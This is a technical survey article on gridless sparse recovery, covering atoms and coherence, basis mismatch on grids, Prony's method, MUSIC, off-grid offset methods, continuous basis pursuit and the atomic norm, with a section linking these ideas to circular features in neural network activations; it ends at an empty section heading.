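# Gridless sparse recovery: atomic norms, continuous dictionaries and curved features in neural networks

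## Background: lists of atoms, grids and continuous families

Sparse recovery means explaining a measured signal as a sum of a few building blocks chosen from a much larger set of candidates. Radar engineers use it to turn an echo into a handful of targets, and microscopists use it to turn a blurred image into the positions of single fluorescent molecules. The building blocks in these examples differ in delay or position, which can take any value in a range, but the standard theory of sparse recovery starts from a finite list of candidates. Gridless methods, most of which were developed in signal processing in the 2010s, search the whole range instead. They have recently become relevant to the study of what neural networks represent internally, because some quantities inside a network appear to vary along curves.

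### A finite list of atoms

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, sets out the vocabulary. The candidates are *atoms*, vectors of length one, and a *dictionary* is a collection of them large enough to span the whole signal space. Call the atoms a_1, …, a_N and let the signal x be a vector of n numbers. A representation of x is a set of coefficients with

x = c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + … + c_N a_N.

If the dictionary has more atoms than the signal has numbers (N > n), x has infinitely many representations. We want the sparsest one, which has the fewest nonzero coefficients. Its coefficients form a *sparse code* for x. *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum* (Chi and Ferreira Da Costa, 2019) justifies this preference by Occam's razor. The preference is useful when a few causes produced the signal.

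Finding the sparsest representation by brute force means trying subsets of atoms, and there are about eight trillion ways to choose five atoms from a thousand. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, describe the general problem as combinatorial. Strohmer (2012), in *Measure What Should be Measured*, notes that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. The usual alternative is to minimize the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, |c_1| + … + |c_N|, instead of the number of nonzero coefficients. This *ℓ1 minimization*, also known as Basis Pursuit, is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard linear or quadratic programming can solve it.

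A toy case shows why the substitute tends to give sparse answers. Take three unit-length atoms in the plane, one along each axis and one along the diagonal between them, and let x = (1, 1). The two axis atoms reproduce x with a total weight of 2, while the diagonal atom alone reproduces it with a weight of √2, about 1.41. Minimizing the total weight therefore selects the single atom.

The substitute does not always succeed, and a good deal depends on how much the atoms resemble each other. Tropp measures this by the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 for an orthonormal basis and close to 1 when two atoms almost coincide. He proves that ℓ1 minimization finds the sparsest representation of every signal made of m atoms, provided that

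m < ½ (1/μ + 1).

Having more atoms than dimensions is enough to push the coherence up, since N atoms in n dimensions have μ ≥ √((N − n) / (n(N − 1))). For 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.07, and a dictionary that reached it would guarantee recovery of signals with up to seven atoms. Guaranteeing recovery of signals with two atoms requires μ below one third.

If two similar atoms of unit length have an inner product of 0.97, swapping one for the other changes the signal by only about a quarter of an atom's length, so a modest amount of noise is enough to mistake one for the other. Ten times the first atom minus ten times the second has a length of only 2.4, so a small discrepancy in the signal can correspond to very large coefficients. Tropp compares this to languages, since Russian is easier to tell from English than from Ukrainian.

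### Sinusoids, and what a grid does to them

The example that runs through most of the gridless literature is a sum of pure tones. Record n equally spaced samples of a tone with frequency f, in cycles per sample. The atom is

a(f) = (1, e^{i2πf}, e^{i2π·2f}, …, e^{i2π(n−1)f}) / √n, with 0 ≤ f < 1,

where complex numbers keep track of amplitude and phase together. To get a finite dictionary out of this family one keeps only the frequencies on a *grid*, and the natural grid is 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. Two atoms whose frequencies differ by δ have an inner product of size

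|K(δ)| = |sin(πnδ)| / (n |sin(πδ)|).

The function K is the *correlation kernel* of the family. It vanishes whenever δ is a nonzero multiple of 1/n (short of a full cycle), so the atoms on the natural grid are orthogonal and their coherence is 0. For tones exactly on the grid, the discrete Fourier transform gives the coefficients directly.

Real tones generally fall between grid points. For a frequency midway between two grid points, δ is 1/(2n), and for large n the correlation with the nearest atom is 2/π, or about 0.64. Lyons (2011), in *Reducing FFT Scalloping Loss Errors Without Multiplication*, gives the same figure: a sine wave's spectral peak falls to 0.637 of its true height at such a midpoint. The rest of the tone spreads over the other grid frequencies with slowly decaying weights. The kernel implies that, for large n, about forty grid atoms are needed to capture 99 per cent of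 the tone's energy. Nichols (2014), in *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search*, describes this as the crux of the "basis mismatch" problem. A signal with S true frequencies needs more than S grid frequencies, so a signal that is sparse in its true frequencies is not sparse in the dictionary.

The obvious repair is a finer grid. The kernel gives the price, here for large n:

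| Grid density (1 = spacing 1/n) | Correlation of neighbouring grid atoms | Correlation of a midway tone with its nearest grid atom | Fraction of the tone's length left over after the best fit with that atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The worst match at one grid density equals the similarity between neighbouring atoms at twice that density, because doubling the density puts a new atom exactly where the match was worst. Any spacing that improves the worst match therefore also makes neighbouring atoms more alike.

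What the finer grid buys is real enough. The leftover roughly halves each time the density doubles, in line with a numerical result of Fannjiang and Liao (2011), in *Coherence-Pattern Guided Compressive Sensing with Unresolved Grids*, who found the gridding error to be roughly inversely proportional to the refinement factor. On the unrefined grid, they warn, the error can be as large as the data themselves. (Their accounting is harsher than the table's, since they move a frequency to the nearest grid point and keep its old amplitude instead of refitting it.)

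A finer grid raises the coherence μ. At twice the natural density μ is already 0.64, and Tropp's condition covers only signals of one atom, as it does on all denser grids. His sharper criterion, which adds up an atom's correlations with several others, does no better here, because every atom has close neighbours on both sides. Fannjiang and Liao took 4,000 atoms for 100 measurements, at 20 times the natural density, and looked at a block of 30 neighbouring atoms. The block's condition number, which bounds how much a relative error in the data can grow in the coefficients, easily exceeded 10^15. Double-precision arithmetic carries about sixteen digits, so rounding alone could ruin the answer.

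Strohmer pointed out that a smaller grid step reduces the gridding error, which occurs when an atom falls between grid points. But it also requires more computation and raises the coherence, so neighboring atoms become nearly indistinguishable.

This does not prove that fine grids fail, because Tropp's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition also depends on the most similar pair of atoms anywhere in the dictionary, even if that pair never occurs together in a signal. Tang, Bhaskar and colleagues (2012), in *Compressed Sensing Off the Grid*, concede that standard analyses are of little use for very dense grids, but they argue that the correlation among the atoms in the signal matters more than the correlation among all candidates. If the signal's frequencies are well separated, its atoms are only weakly correlated, however fine the grid is.

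### From a list of coefficients to a measure

If the density of the candidates is not the real obstacle, one may as well let it go to infinity. The model becomes

x = Σ c_j a(θ_j),

a short sum in which each parameter θ_j may take any value in an interval, on a circle or in some region of higher dimension. The family of all the a(θ) is a *continuous dictionary*. For tones, θ is the frequency.

In this form the problem has an awkward side. The signal depends linearly on the weights c_j but not on the parameters θ_j, and a direct search over frequencies can get stuck at many wrong answers. The grid, for all its faults, kept everything linear. A change of bookkeeping restores that advantage. Instead of a list with one coefficient per grid point, take a *measure* ν, a distribution of weight over the whole range of θ (the weights may be negative or complex), and write

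x = ∫ a(θ) dν(θ).

Now x is linear in ν, and the unknown positions are encoded in where ν puts its weight. Each true atom is a *spike*, with its whole weight c_j at the single point θ_j. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa use the same picture for physical data, where the spikes may be the firing times of neurons or the locations of fluorescent molecules. A grid allows ν to put weight only at the listed points, so a tone midway between two grid points becomes dozens of smaller spikes, all in the wrong place, instead of one.

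The n samples alone do not determine the measure ν. For tones, they fix n Fourier coefficients of ν and leave the others free, so adding a ripple such as cos(2πnθ) to ν changes none of the samples. Sparsity restores uniqueness because, as Chi and Ferreira Da Costa note, no two different sets of at most n/2 spikes produce the same x.

Uniqueness does not provide a way to find the spikes. The natural candidate is the continuous counterpart of ℓ1 minimization, which chooses the measure with the smallest total mass among all those that reproduce x. This mass is the measure's *total variation norm*, which equals Σ |c_j| for a set of spikes. (Image processing uses the name "total variation" for something else.) The problem is still convex but has infinitely many unknowns. For tones, the atomic norm, an equivalent formulation in terms of the signal x, made it a finite computation.

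### Circles in activation space

Nearly the same formulas appear in the study of neural networks. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called the activation, and *activation space* is the space of these vectors. A common working hypothesis is that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each *feature*, or property of the input, such as a mention of a dog. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this as h = Σ f_i w_i, which is the finite dictionary in different notation. *Superposition* means that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, so a readout along one of them also picks up the others, which is called interference.

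A neural network's dictionary is not known in advance, so a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns one from recorded activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. In the basic version, the encoder is a matrix followed by a cut-off that sets negative values to zero. The decoder sums the learned directions, weighted by these coefficients, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the sum is close to the original activation. The encoder computes the coefficients in one pass, whereas ℓ1 minimization solves a new optimization problem for every signal.

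All of this presumes a list of directions. Now take a quantity that goes round, such as the hour of the day, and suppose that the network stores it as

a(θ) = u cos θ + v sin θ,

where u and v are two perpendicular directions of length one. As θ goes from 0° to 360°, a(θ) traces a circle in activation space. (Evidence that trained networks contain curves of this kind has accumulated since 2023.) The correlation kernel of the circle is simply cos(θ − θ′). An SAE that placed eight directions evenly around it would have neighbours with a correlation of 0.71, and a true angle halfway between two of them would match the nearest at 0.92. With sixteen directions the figures are 0.92 and 0.98. The grid dilemma is back, in two dimensions.

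All the circle's atoms lie in one plane, so the sum of any two is a multiple of a third. For example, a(0°) + a(90°) = √2 a(45°). One circle can therefore convey only one angle at a time, whereas n samples can convey up to n/2 separate tones.

A few directions in a plane are also not enough to show whether there is a circle at all. Shi and colleagues discuss three feature directions at 120° to each other, a layout that small networks do learn in training. If the features are nonnegative, a simple decoder recovers each one without error when it is active alone, but when all three are equally active they cancel to zero. The same three vectors could also be three points on a circle, that is, three values of a single feature. Telling the cases apart requires looking at which activations occur. A continuously varying angle would fill the gaps between the three directions, while three separate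 features that rarely coincide would leave the gaps mostly empty.

If a network does store an angle this way, the question is whether one atom with an adjustable θ describes the feature better than a list of fixed directions, or better than just the plane through u and v. Another question is how much of the theory still holds when u and v are unknown and many such circles overlap in the same layer.

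## Up to 2011: exact algebraic methods, finer grids and estimated offsets

Grids came fairly late to this field. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa trace the oldest method for finding frequencies to Gaspard de Prony in 1795, and it uses no list of candidate frequencies.

### Prony's method for two tones

Take two tones sampled at equal intervals and write z_j = e^{i2πf_j}. Leaving out the common factor 1/√n, sample number k is

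x_k = c_1 z_1^k + c_2 z_2^k.

Prony's method finds z_1 and z_2 first and leaves the weights for later. The two numbers are the roots of

(z − z_1)(z − z_2) = z² − s z + p, with s = z_1 + z_2 and p = z_1 z_2.

So z_1² = s z_1 − p, and the same holds for z_2. Multiplying these two identities by c_1 z_1^k and c_2 z_2^k and adding them gives

x_{k+2} = s x_{k+1} − p x_k.

The weights now enter the equation only through the samples, and the equation is linear in the unknowns s and p. Four samples give two such equations, enough to solve for both.

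Suppose the frequencies are 1/12 and 1/6 and the weights are 2 and 1. The samples are then 3, 2.23 + 1.87i, 0.50 + 2.60i and −1 + 2i, and the equations read

0.50 + 2.60i = s(2.23 + 1.87i) − 3p

−1 + 2i = s(0.50 + 2.60i) − p(2.23 + 1.87i).

Their solution is s = 1.37 + 1.37i and p = i. The quadratic z² − sz + p has two roots of length one, at angles of 30° and 60°, which correspond to frequencies 1/12 and 1/6. The first two samples then fix the weights. The natural grid for four samples has a spacing of 1/4, so the method has separated two off-grid tones a third of a grid step apart. For r tones, the polynomial has degree r and the method needs 2r samples, which matches the limit of n/2 tones for a unique answer.

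The method is sensitive to noise. The determinant of the two equations is x_0 x_2 − x_1² = c_1 c_2 (z_1 − z_2)². Halving the gap between two close frequencies divides this determinant by about four, so a small error in the samples has about four times the effect on the solution. Later variants tolerate noise better, for instance by fitting the recurrence to many more samples than the minimum.

Prony's method also requires the right number of tones. Assuming a single tone in the example gives z = x_1/x_0 and a frequency of 0.11, which lies between the two true values. Assuming three tones leaves the noiseless equations without a unique solution, and with noisy data the third root is an artefact of the noise. The samples must be evenly spaced too, because the recurrence relates each sample to the ones at fixed distances before it.

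### MUSIC

MUSIC (multiple signal classification), which Ralph Schmidt presented in a Stanford thesis of 1981, deals with noise by pooling many recordings of the same sources. Its classic use is direction finding. A plane wave from a distant source reaches the sensors of an array one after another. If the sensors stand in a line, half a wavelength apart, the delays produce exactly the tone atom from the previous section, with f = ½ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the line and the direction of the source. One simultaneous reading of all M sensors is a *snapshot*,

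y(t) = s_1(t) a(θ_1) + … + s_K(t) a(θ_K) + noise.

The source signals s_k(t) change from snapshot to snapshot while the atoms stay the same, so without noise every snapshot lies in the K-dimensional subspace that the K atoms span.

The method estimates this subspace from the covariance matrix of the snapshots. The K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues approximately span it, and the other M − K eigenvectors span its orthogonal complement, the noise subspace. The atom of a true source has almost no component in the noise subspace. For each angle θ, MUSIC computes the length of the atom's component in the noise subspace and plots the reciprocal, so the sources show up as sharp peaks. In practice one evaluates the curve at a list of angles, but the model doesn't depend on that list, so one can later evaluate the curve as finely as one likes.

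According to *A Sparse Signal Reconstruction Perspective for Source Localization with Sensor Arrays* (Malioutov, Çetin and Willsky, 2005), MUSIC needs a moderately high signal-to-noise ratio, enough snapshots, and sources that are not strongly correlated to separate close sources. Correlation matters because, if two source signals rise and fall in fixed proportion, the snapshots contain only one fixed mixture of the two atoms, and neither atom lies in the estimated subspace. MUSIC does not need equally spaced sensors, though its relatives Root-MUSIC and ESPRIT need a linear array. Like Prony's method, MUSIC needs to be given the number of sources. With four sources and eight sensors, Malioutov and colleagues found that assuming too few sources widened the peaks and could remove some of them, while a large overestimate produced spurious peaks.

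Their own method, ℓ1-SVD, returns to a grid. It first uses a singular value decomposition of the data matrix to compress the snapshots into about as many vectors as there are sources. It then gives each candidate direction a single strength, the square root of the sum of its squared weights over those vectors, and minimizes the sum of the strengths subject to a bound on the misfit. This makes the method explain all snapshots with the same few directions.

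In simulations with eight sensors, 200 snapshots and two sources at 62° and 67°, both MUSIC and ℓ1-SVD separated the sources when the signal power was ten times the noise power (10 dB), but only ℓ1-SVD did when the two powers were equal (0 dB). It was also the only method tested that separated two sources with a correlation of 0.99. A wrong guess at the number of sources hardly changed its output. The output was more sensitive to the bound on the misfit, and choosing that bound requires some knowledge of the noise level. A bound three times too low produced spurious peaks, and a bound about five times the proper value made one of the two sources disappear.

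### Refining the grid near the peaks

A grid method that beats MUSIC at separating sources still reports only grid angles. Making the whole grid finer is expensive, since the cost of ℓ1-SVD grows with the cube of the number of grid points. Malioutov and colleagues therefore refined it only where the first solution had found something:

1. Solve the problem on a uniform grid with a spacing of 1° or 2°.
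2. Around each peak, keep an interval of two grid spacings to either side.
3. Fill these intervals with points at a third of the old spacing, and solve again.
4. Repeat until the grid is fine enough, which takes about five rounds.

Five rounds of refinement from a 1° grid reduce the spacing to 1/243 of a degree, with thirteen points per source in each round. A uniform grid that fine would have about 44,000 points. On a computer of the time, the solver took roughly five seconds for three sources on 180 points. If solving time grows as the cube of the number of points, the uniform grid would have taken more than two years.

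Except at very low signal-to-noise ratios, the variance of the refined estimates for two uncorrelated sources about 30° apart matched the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance any unbiased estimator can reach. So refinement removes the effect of the grid when the first solution is right.

The procedure cannot correct a wrong first solution. On a 1° grid, each interval reaches 2° to either side of its peak, and later rounds contain no candidates outside the intervals. Suppose the first solution merges two sources 6° apart into one peak halfway between them. Both true directions are then 3° from the peak, so further rounds only refine the estimate of a wrong angle. Later rounds also cannot recover a source that produces no peak in the first. Malioutov and colleagues warn against starting with too rough a grid, though their concern is bias. The grid they recommend starting with is already fine.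 For eight sensors and directions near 90°, steps of 1° make it about fourteen times as dense as a grid with the natural spacing 1/n. This makes a source less likely to fall between candidates, but it also makes the dictionary highly coherent from the outset.

ℓ1-SVD also gives biased estimates when sources are close together. With one source fixed at 42° and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the estimates were biased until the two sources were about 20° apart. The sparsity penalty causes this bias, so a finer grid does not remove it.

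### Moving an atom along its tangent

Instead of adding atoms, one can keep a coarse grid and let each atom move a little. Three groups published versions of this idea in 2010 and 2011, and all of them make use of the derivative of the atom. Taylor's theorem gives

a(θ + δ) = a(θ) + δ a′(θ) + ½ δ² a″(θ) + …,

and for a small offset δ the first two terms may be enough:

a(θ + δ) ≈ a(θ) + δ a′(θ).

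For a tone, the step can be checked entry by entry. Entry k of a(f + δ) is entry k of a(f) multiplied by e^{i2πkδ}, which is approximately 1 + i2πkδ. So the derivative a′(f) is the atom with each entry k multiplied by i2πk. The atoms form a curve with tangent direction a′(f), and the approximation replaces a short piece of the curve with a piece of its tangent line.

How much this gains can be computed exactly. Fit a tone at distance δ from a grid frequency by the best combination of the grid atom and its tangent, with both coefficients free. For large n, and with u = πnδ, the squared fraction of the tone's length that remains is

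1 − (sin u / u)² − 3 ((sin u − u cos u) / u²)².

The first two terms alone give the remainder from the previous section, which leaves out the tangent. The remainders with and without the tangent compare as follows at the midpoint between two grid frequencies.

| Grid spacing | Left over with the nearest atom | Left over with the nearest atom and its tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 1/(2n) | 0.44 | 0.09 |
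| 1/(4n) | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Halving the grid spacing divides the remainder by about four with the tangent, instead of two without it. Reducing the remainder to 0.09 would take a grid at about ten times the natural density with atoms alone, but only twice the natural density with the tangent, which requires two columns per grid point.

These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because free coefficients need not correspond to any real offset. At spacing 1/n, the best fit midway between grid points implies an offset of 0.61/n, but the true offset is 0.5/n. If k is counted from the middle of the samples, inserting the true offset and refitting only the weight leaves a residual of 0.33, which is hardly worse. The residual rises to 0.62 if k is counted from one end, because the derivative then contains a large multiple of the atom itself. That multiple represents a phase rotation, which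 a linear approximation fits poorly.

The harder problem appears once the weight is unknown too. An atom with weight c and offset δ contributes

c a(θ + δ) ≈ c a(θ) + cδ a′(θ),

and summing over a grid θ_1, …, θ_N gives x ≈ Σ c_j a(θ_j) + Σ c_j δ_j a′(θ_j). With the offsets fixed the model is linear in the weights, and with the weights fixed it is linear in the offsets. Together they enter as a product, which makes the model *bilinear*, and fitting it is in general not a convex problem. The trouble is already visible in a single product: the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give cδ = 1, but their average (0, 0) gives 0, so a point halfway between two perfect fits can be a bad one.

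Treating b_j = c_j δ_j as a separate unknown would make the model linear again. But then a tangent could be active while its atom has weight zero, or the ratio b_j/c_j could describe a shift of several grid cells, far outside the range where the tangent approximation is accurate. The three groups differ mainly in how they prevent these problems.

### Penalties and priors on the offset

Zhu, Leus and Giannakis (2010), in *Sparsity-Cognizant Total Least-Squares for Perturbed Compressive Sampling*, treat the offset as an error in the dictionary. Ordinary least squares puts all the discrepancy into the data, while total least squares also allows the matrix to be wrong. Their general formulation looks for weights c, a matrix correction E and a data correction e that minimize

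‖E‖² + ‖e‖² + λ Σ |c_j|, subject to x + e = (A + E)c,

where the columns of A are the grid atoms and the norms sum squared entries. For direction finding they restrict column j of E to δ_j a′(θ_j), so that the correction has one unknown per grid point.

Their practical algorithm alternates between updating the weights with the offsets fixed, which is a Lasso problem (least squares with an ℓ1 penalty), and updating the offsets with the weights fixed, which has a closed-form solution. The objective never increases, and the iterates converge at least to a stationary point, which need not be the global minimum. For the general problem, Zhu and colleagues also built a slower search that comes within any chosen tolerance of the global optimum but isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The alternating method did about as well as this search on a small example, a 6 × 10 matrix with two nonzero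 weights.

In their direction-finding test, eight antennas recorded a single snapshot at 20 dB from two sources at −9° and 1°, each halfway between two points of a 2° grid. The Lasso returned four nonzero weights, two around each source. Their structured method returned only two nonzero weights, at −10° and 0°, with offsets to correct these angles. This is the desired behaviour, but the test covers only one configuration, with the sources 10° apart.

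The squared penalty on the offsets corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which favours small offsets and sets no limit on their size. But a true offset is as likely to be near the edge of its grid cell as near the centre, and it never lies outside the cell. Yang, Xie and Zhang (2011), in *Off-grid Direction of Arrival Estimation Using Sparse Bayesian Inference*, object to the Gaussian prior for these reasons. They instead use a uniform prior on the interval from −r/2 to r/2, where r is the grid spacing. They also count sensor positions from the middle of the array to reduce the approximation error, whereas Zhu and colleagues count from one end.

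Their model gives each grid direction its own variance, shared by all snapshots, and a prior that favours small variances pushes most of the weights towards zero. The algorithm repeatedly computes the mean and covariance of the weights from the current variances, noise level and offsets, then updates those three quantities. It updates the offsets by minimizing a quadratic function within the bounds ±r/2, and only for the K strongest directions, since an offset has no meaning where there is no source. The posterior probability that the algorithm maximizes rises with every round, but the problem is nonconvex, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such Bayesian methods have fewer recovery guarantees than ℓ1 minimization.

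The main experiment compares the method with ℓ1-SVD. In each of 200 trials, an array of eight sensors took 200 snapshots of two sources, whose directions were drawn at random from 58°–62° and 86°–90°, at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 and 10 dB. A method that can only return grid points has a mean squared error of at least r²/12, however little noise there is. The table gives the square root of this lower bound and the average computing times at 10 dB.

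| Grid spacing r | Lowest possible root-mean-square error on the grid | Time, ℓ1-SVD | Time, Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.14° | 0.60 s | 10.2 s |
| 1° | 0.29° | 0.41 s | 0.78 s |
| 2° | 0.58° | 0.32 s | 0.10 s |
| 4° | 1.15° | 0.29 s | 0.03 s |

The Bayesian method had the smaller error in all eight combinations of spacing and noise, and in most of them its error was below the floor. Its advantage was largest on coarse grids and at 10 dB, where the grid causes more of the error than the noise does. Yang and colleagues recommend a spacing of 2°, at which the Bayesian method is also faster.

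A second test compared the method with sparse total least squares, using one snapshot at 20 dB. Its mean squared error was about seven times smaller on a 2° grid and nearly five times smaller on a 4° grid, even though λ in sparse total least squares was tuned to minimize the error.

Three features of the design favour the Bayesian method. The algorithm knew the number of sources, the sources were at least 24° apart, and ℓ1-SVD ran on a fixed grid, without the refinement that Malioutov and colleagues had introduced to get below this floor. The coarse grids were also fairly dense. Even 4° steps give more than three times the natural density for eight sensors near 90°, and at that spacing the tangent lowers the worst remainder from about 0.25 to 0.03. The experiment shows that offsets work where the linear approximation is good, but it does not test close sources.

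### Continuous basis pursuit

In *Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals With Continuous Basis Pursuit*, Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli (2011) found a way to keep the problem convex. They consider a known waveform that occurs at several unknown times with nonnegative amplitudes, so θ is a time shift.

Ekanadham and colleagues begin by explaining why ordinary ℓ1 minimization splits one event between two neighbouring grid points. In the tone example, with a grid spacing of 1/(2n), the best single atom for a tone midway between grid points has a weight of 0.90 and leaves a residual 0.44 times the tone's length. Using both neighbours, with a weight of 0.55 each, reduces the residual to 0.10. The total weight rises only from 0.90 to 1.10, so the better fit outweighs the small increase in the ℓ1 penalty. They point out that raising the penalty doesn't fix this, because the reconstruction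 is already poor by the time one of the two weights is forced to zero, however small the spacing.

In the Taylor version of their method, each grid point has two columns, a(θ_j) and a′(θ_j), with separate coefficients c_j and b_j. For grid spacing Δ the constraints are

c_j ≥ 0 and |b_j| ≤ (Δ/2) c_j.

The allowed set is convex because the average of any two pairs that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them. The constraints also force b_j to be zero when c_j is zero and keep the offset b_j/c_j within its cell, which rules out both misuses of a free tangent. The objective is the squared misfit plus a penalty on Σ c_j. The penalty excludes the derivative coefficients b_j, so it is smaller for one atom with an offset than for two neighbours. Standard software finds the global minimum from any starting point, without alternating updates.

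Convexity requires the sign condition. Adding a negated copy of every atom would allow real weights of either sign. But the weight of a tone is complex and can have any phase. A pair (c, b) then describes a shifted tone only if b/c is real, and averaging does not preserve this property. For example, the pairs (1, h) and (i, −ih) have the real ratios h and −h, but their average has the ratio −ih. The constraints therefore do not carry over directly to the frequency problem.

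The second version replaces the tangent line by an arc. Shifting a waveform does not change its length, so all its shifted copies lie on a sphere, and by symmetry the curve they trace has the same curvature everywhere. Ekanadham and colleagues approximate each piece of it by the circular arc through a(θ_j − Δ/2), a(θ_j) and a(θ_j + Δ/2). If the arc has radius ρ and spans an angle α to either side of its middle, then

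a(θ_j + δ) ≈ m + ρ cos(2αδ/Δ) v + ρ sin(2αδ/Δ) w,

where m is the centre of the circle and v and w are perpendicular directions of length one. All three are combinations of the three atoms on the arc. A point on the arc with weight c has coefficients (c, p, q) with p² + q² = ρ²c², and the set of such points is not convex, because a chord between two of them cuts through the inside of the circle. The method therefore allows p² + q² ≤ ρ²c², keeps the arc's end points as limits through p ≥ ρc cos α, and solves the resulting convex problem. Afterwards it projects each solution back onto the arc and reads the offset from the angle.

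An arc follows the curve much more closely than a line does. For tones with the middle sample as origin and a grid spacing of 1/n, the formula is exact at the grid points and midpoints. Its error in between is at most about 0.04, compared with 0.32 for the tangent. Ekanadham and colleagues report a similar gain for a waveform shaped like the derivative of a Gaussian, where the arc was about ten times as accurate as a second-order Taylor expansion. As the grid spacing shrinks, however, both errors fall at the same rate. In their recovery experiments, the arc version clearly outperformed the Taylor version, and the Taylor version clearly outperformed ordinary ℓ1 minimization. Both generally matched or exceeded the accuracy of the ordinary method on much coarser grids.

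*Spectral Compressive Sensing with Polar Interpolation* (2013) applied the arc to frequency estimation. *Root Sparse Bayesian Learning for Off-Grid DOA Estimation* (2016) kept the Bayesian approach but dropped the linear offset, instead treating the positions of the grid points as unknowns and adjusting them in each round.

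## 2010 to 2012: the atomic norm and its semidefinite program

Continuous basis pursuit stayed convex by replacing each short piece of the curve of atoms with a line or an arc. Minimizing the total weight over all the exact atoms is also convex, but it has infinitely many unknowns. For tones, this problem is equivalent to an optimization over a single matrix with n + 1 rows.

### The gauge of a convex hull

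Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, start from any set A of atoms, finite or infinite, and form its convex hull conv(A), the set of all weighted averages of atoms. The *atomic norm* of x is the smallest factor by which one must stretch the hull to make it contain x:

‖x‖_A = inf { t > 0 : x ∈ t · conv(A) }.

In convex analysis this function is the *gauge* of the hull. It measures total weight. If x = Σ c_k a_k with nonnegative weights that add up to t, then x/t is a weighted average of atoms, so x lies in t · conv(A). Conversely, every point of t · conv(A) is t times such an average. Hence

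‖x‖_A = inf { Σ c_k : x = Σ c_k a_k, c_k ≥ 0, a_k ∈ A }.

The weights here are nonnegative, so A must contain −a along with each atom a to allow negative weights. To allow complex weights, it must contain e^{iφ}a for each atom a and every phase φ. If A has this symmetry and its atoms span the space, the gauge is a norm. Finite sums are enough even if A is infinite, because in p real dimensions every point of the hull is a weighted average of at most p + 1 atoms.

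The toy dictionary in the background section had one atom along each axis of the plane and one along the diagonal. These atoms and their negatives are the corners of a hexagon. The vector (1, 1) is √2 times the diagonal atom, which is one of these corners, so the vector's atomic norm is √2, the same weight that ℓ1 minimization gave.

If A contains only the unit vectors along the p axes and their negatives, the atomic norm is the ℓ1 norm. Only the atoms e_i and −e_i contribute to the coordinate x_i, and using both would take more weight than using one, so the smallest total weight is Σ |x_i|.

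Let A be the set of rank-one matrices of length one, where a matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a singular value decomposition X = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, X is a combination of these atoms with total weight Σ σ_i. No other decomposition has a smaller total weight. To prove this, take W = Σ u_i v_iᵀ. Its inner product with X is Σ σ_i, and its inner product with any atom is at most one, because W does not lengthen any vector. So if X = Σ c_k A_k with c_k ≥ 0, then Σ σ_i ≤ Σ c_k. The atomic norm of X is therefore the sum of its singular values, which is the *nuclear norm*, a standard penalty for finding low-rank matrices.

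Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that a reasonable penalty takes the same value on every atom. If such a penalty is convex, it cannot rise above that value between one atom and another, so moving from an atom toward any other atom does not raise it. For the atomic norm, these directions and their combinations are the only ones that do not raise the penalty. Having fewer such directions makes recovery easier, because minimizing the norm subject to linear measurements returns the true signal if and only if every change that leaves the measurements unchanged raises the norm. The atomic norm is therefore the best convex choice, but only "in some sense", as Chandrasekaran and colleagues put it, and their argument concerns signals that consist of a single atom.

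They also bound the number of measurements needed when each measurement is a weighted sum of all the signal's entries, with random Gaussian weights. For a vector with s nonzero entries out of p, 2s log(p/s) + 5s/4 measurements suffice with high probability, which is about 60 for five nonzero entries out of a thousand. Individual samples of a sum of tones are not weighted sums of this kind, so recovering tones from such samples required a separate theorem.

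### Total mass and the dual norm

For a continuous dictionary, the atomic norm equals the smallest total variation norm of any measure ν with x = ∫ a(θ) dν(θ). Every finite decomposition of x is a measure made of spikes, and its mass is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so the smallest mass is at most the atomic norm. Conversely, a measure of mass t, however spread out, expresses x/t as an average of atoms with suitable phases. This average lies in the hull, so the atomic norm is at most t. A smooth spread of weight can therefore have the same total as the best finite set of spikes, but never a smaller one. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa remark that the literature uses both the atomic norm and total variation viewpoints.

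The matrix W in the nuclear norm argument has a counterpart for every set of atoms. The *dual norm* of a vector q is

‖q‖*_A = max { Re⟨q, x⟩ : ‖x‖_A ≤ 1 }.

The vectors x with ‖x‖_A ≤ 1 form the convex hull, and a linear function on a convex hull reaches its maximum at an atom. With the best choice of phase, this gives

‖q‖*_A = max over θ of |⟨q, a(θ)⟩|.

So the dual norm is the largest correlation of q with any atom. (For the circle of the background section, within its own plane, the hull is a disc and both norms are ordinary length.)

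Take any q whose dual norm is at most one, and any decomposition x = Σ c_k a(θ_k). Then

Re⟨q, x⟩ ≤ Σ |c_k| |⟨q, a(θ_k)⟩| ≤ Σ |c_k|.

Every such q thus gives a lower bound on the atomic norm, and the best q attains the norm. Equality holds exactly when the function Q(θ) = ⟨q, a(θ)⟩ satisfies Q(θ_k) = c_k/|c_k| for every active atom a(θ_k). A function Q that takes these values and never exceeds one in magnitude therefore proves that the decomposition is optimal, and is called a *dual certificate*. If |Q| is also strictly below one everywhere else and the active atoms are linearly independent, no other decomposition is optimal.

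### A semidefinite program for tones

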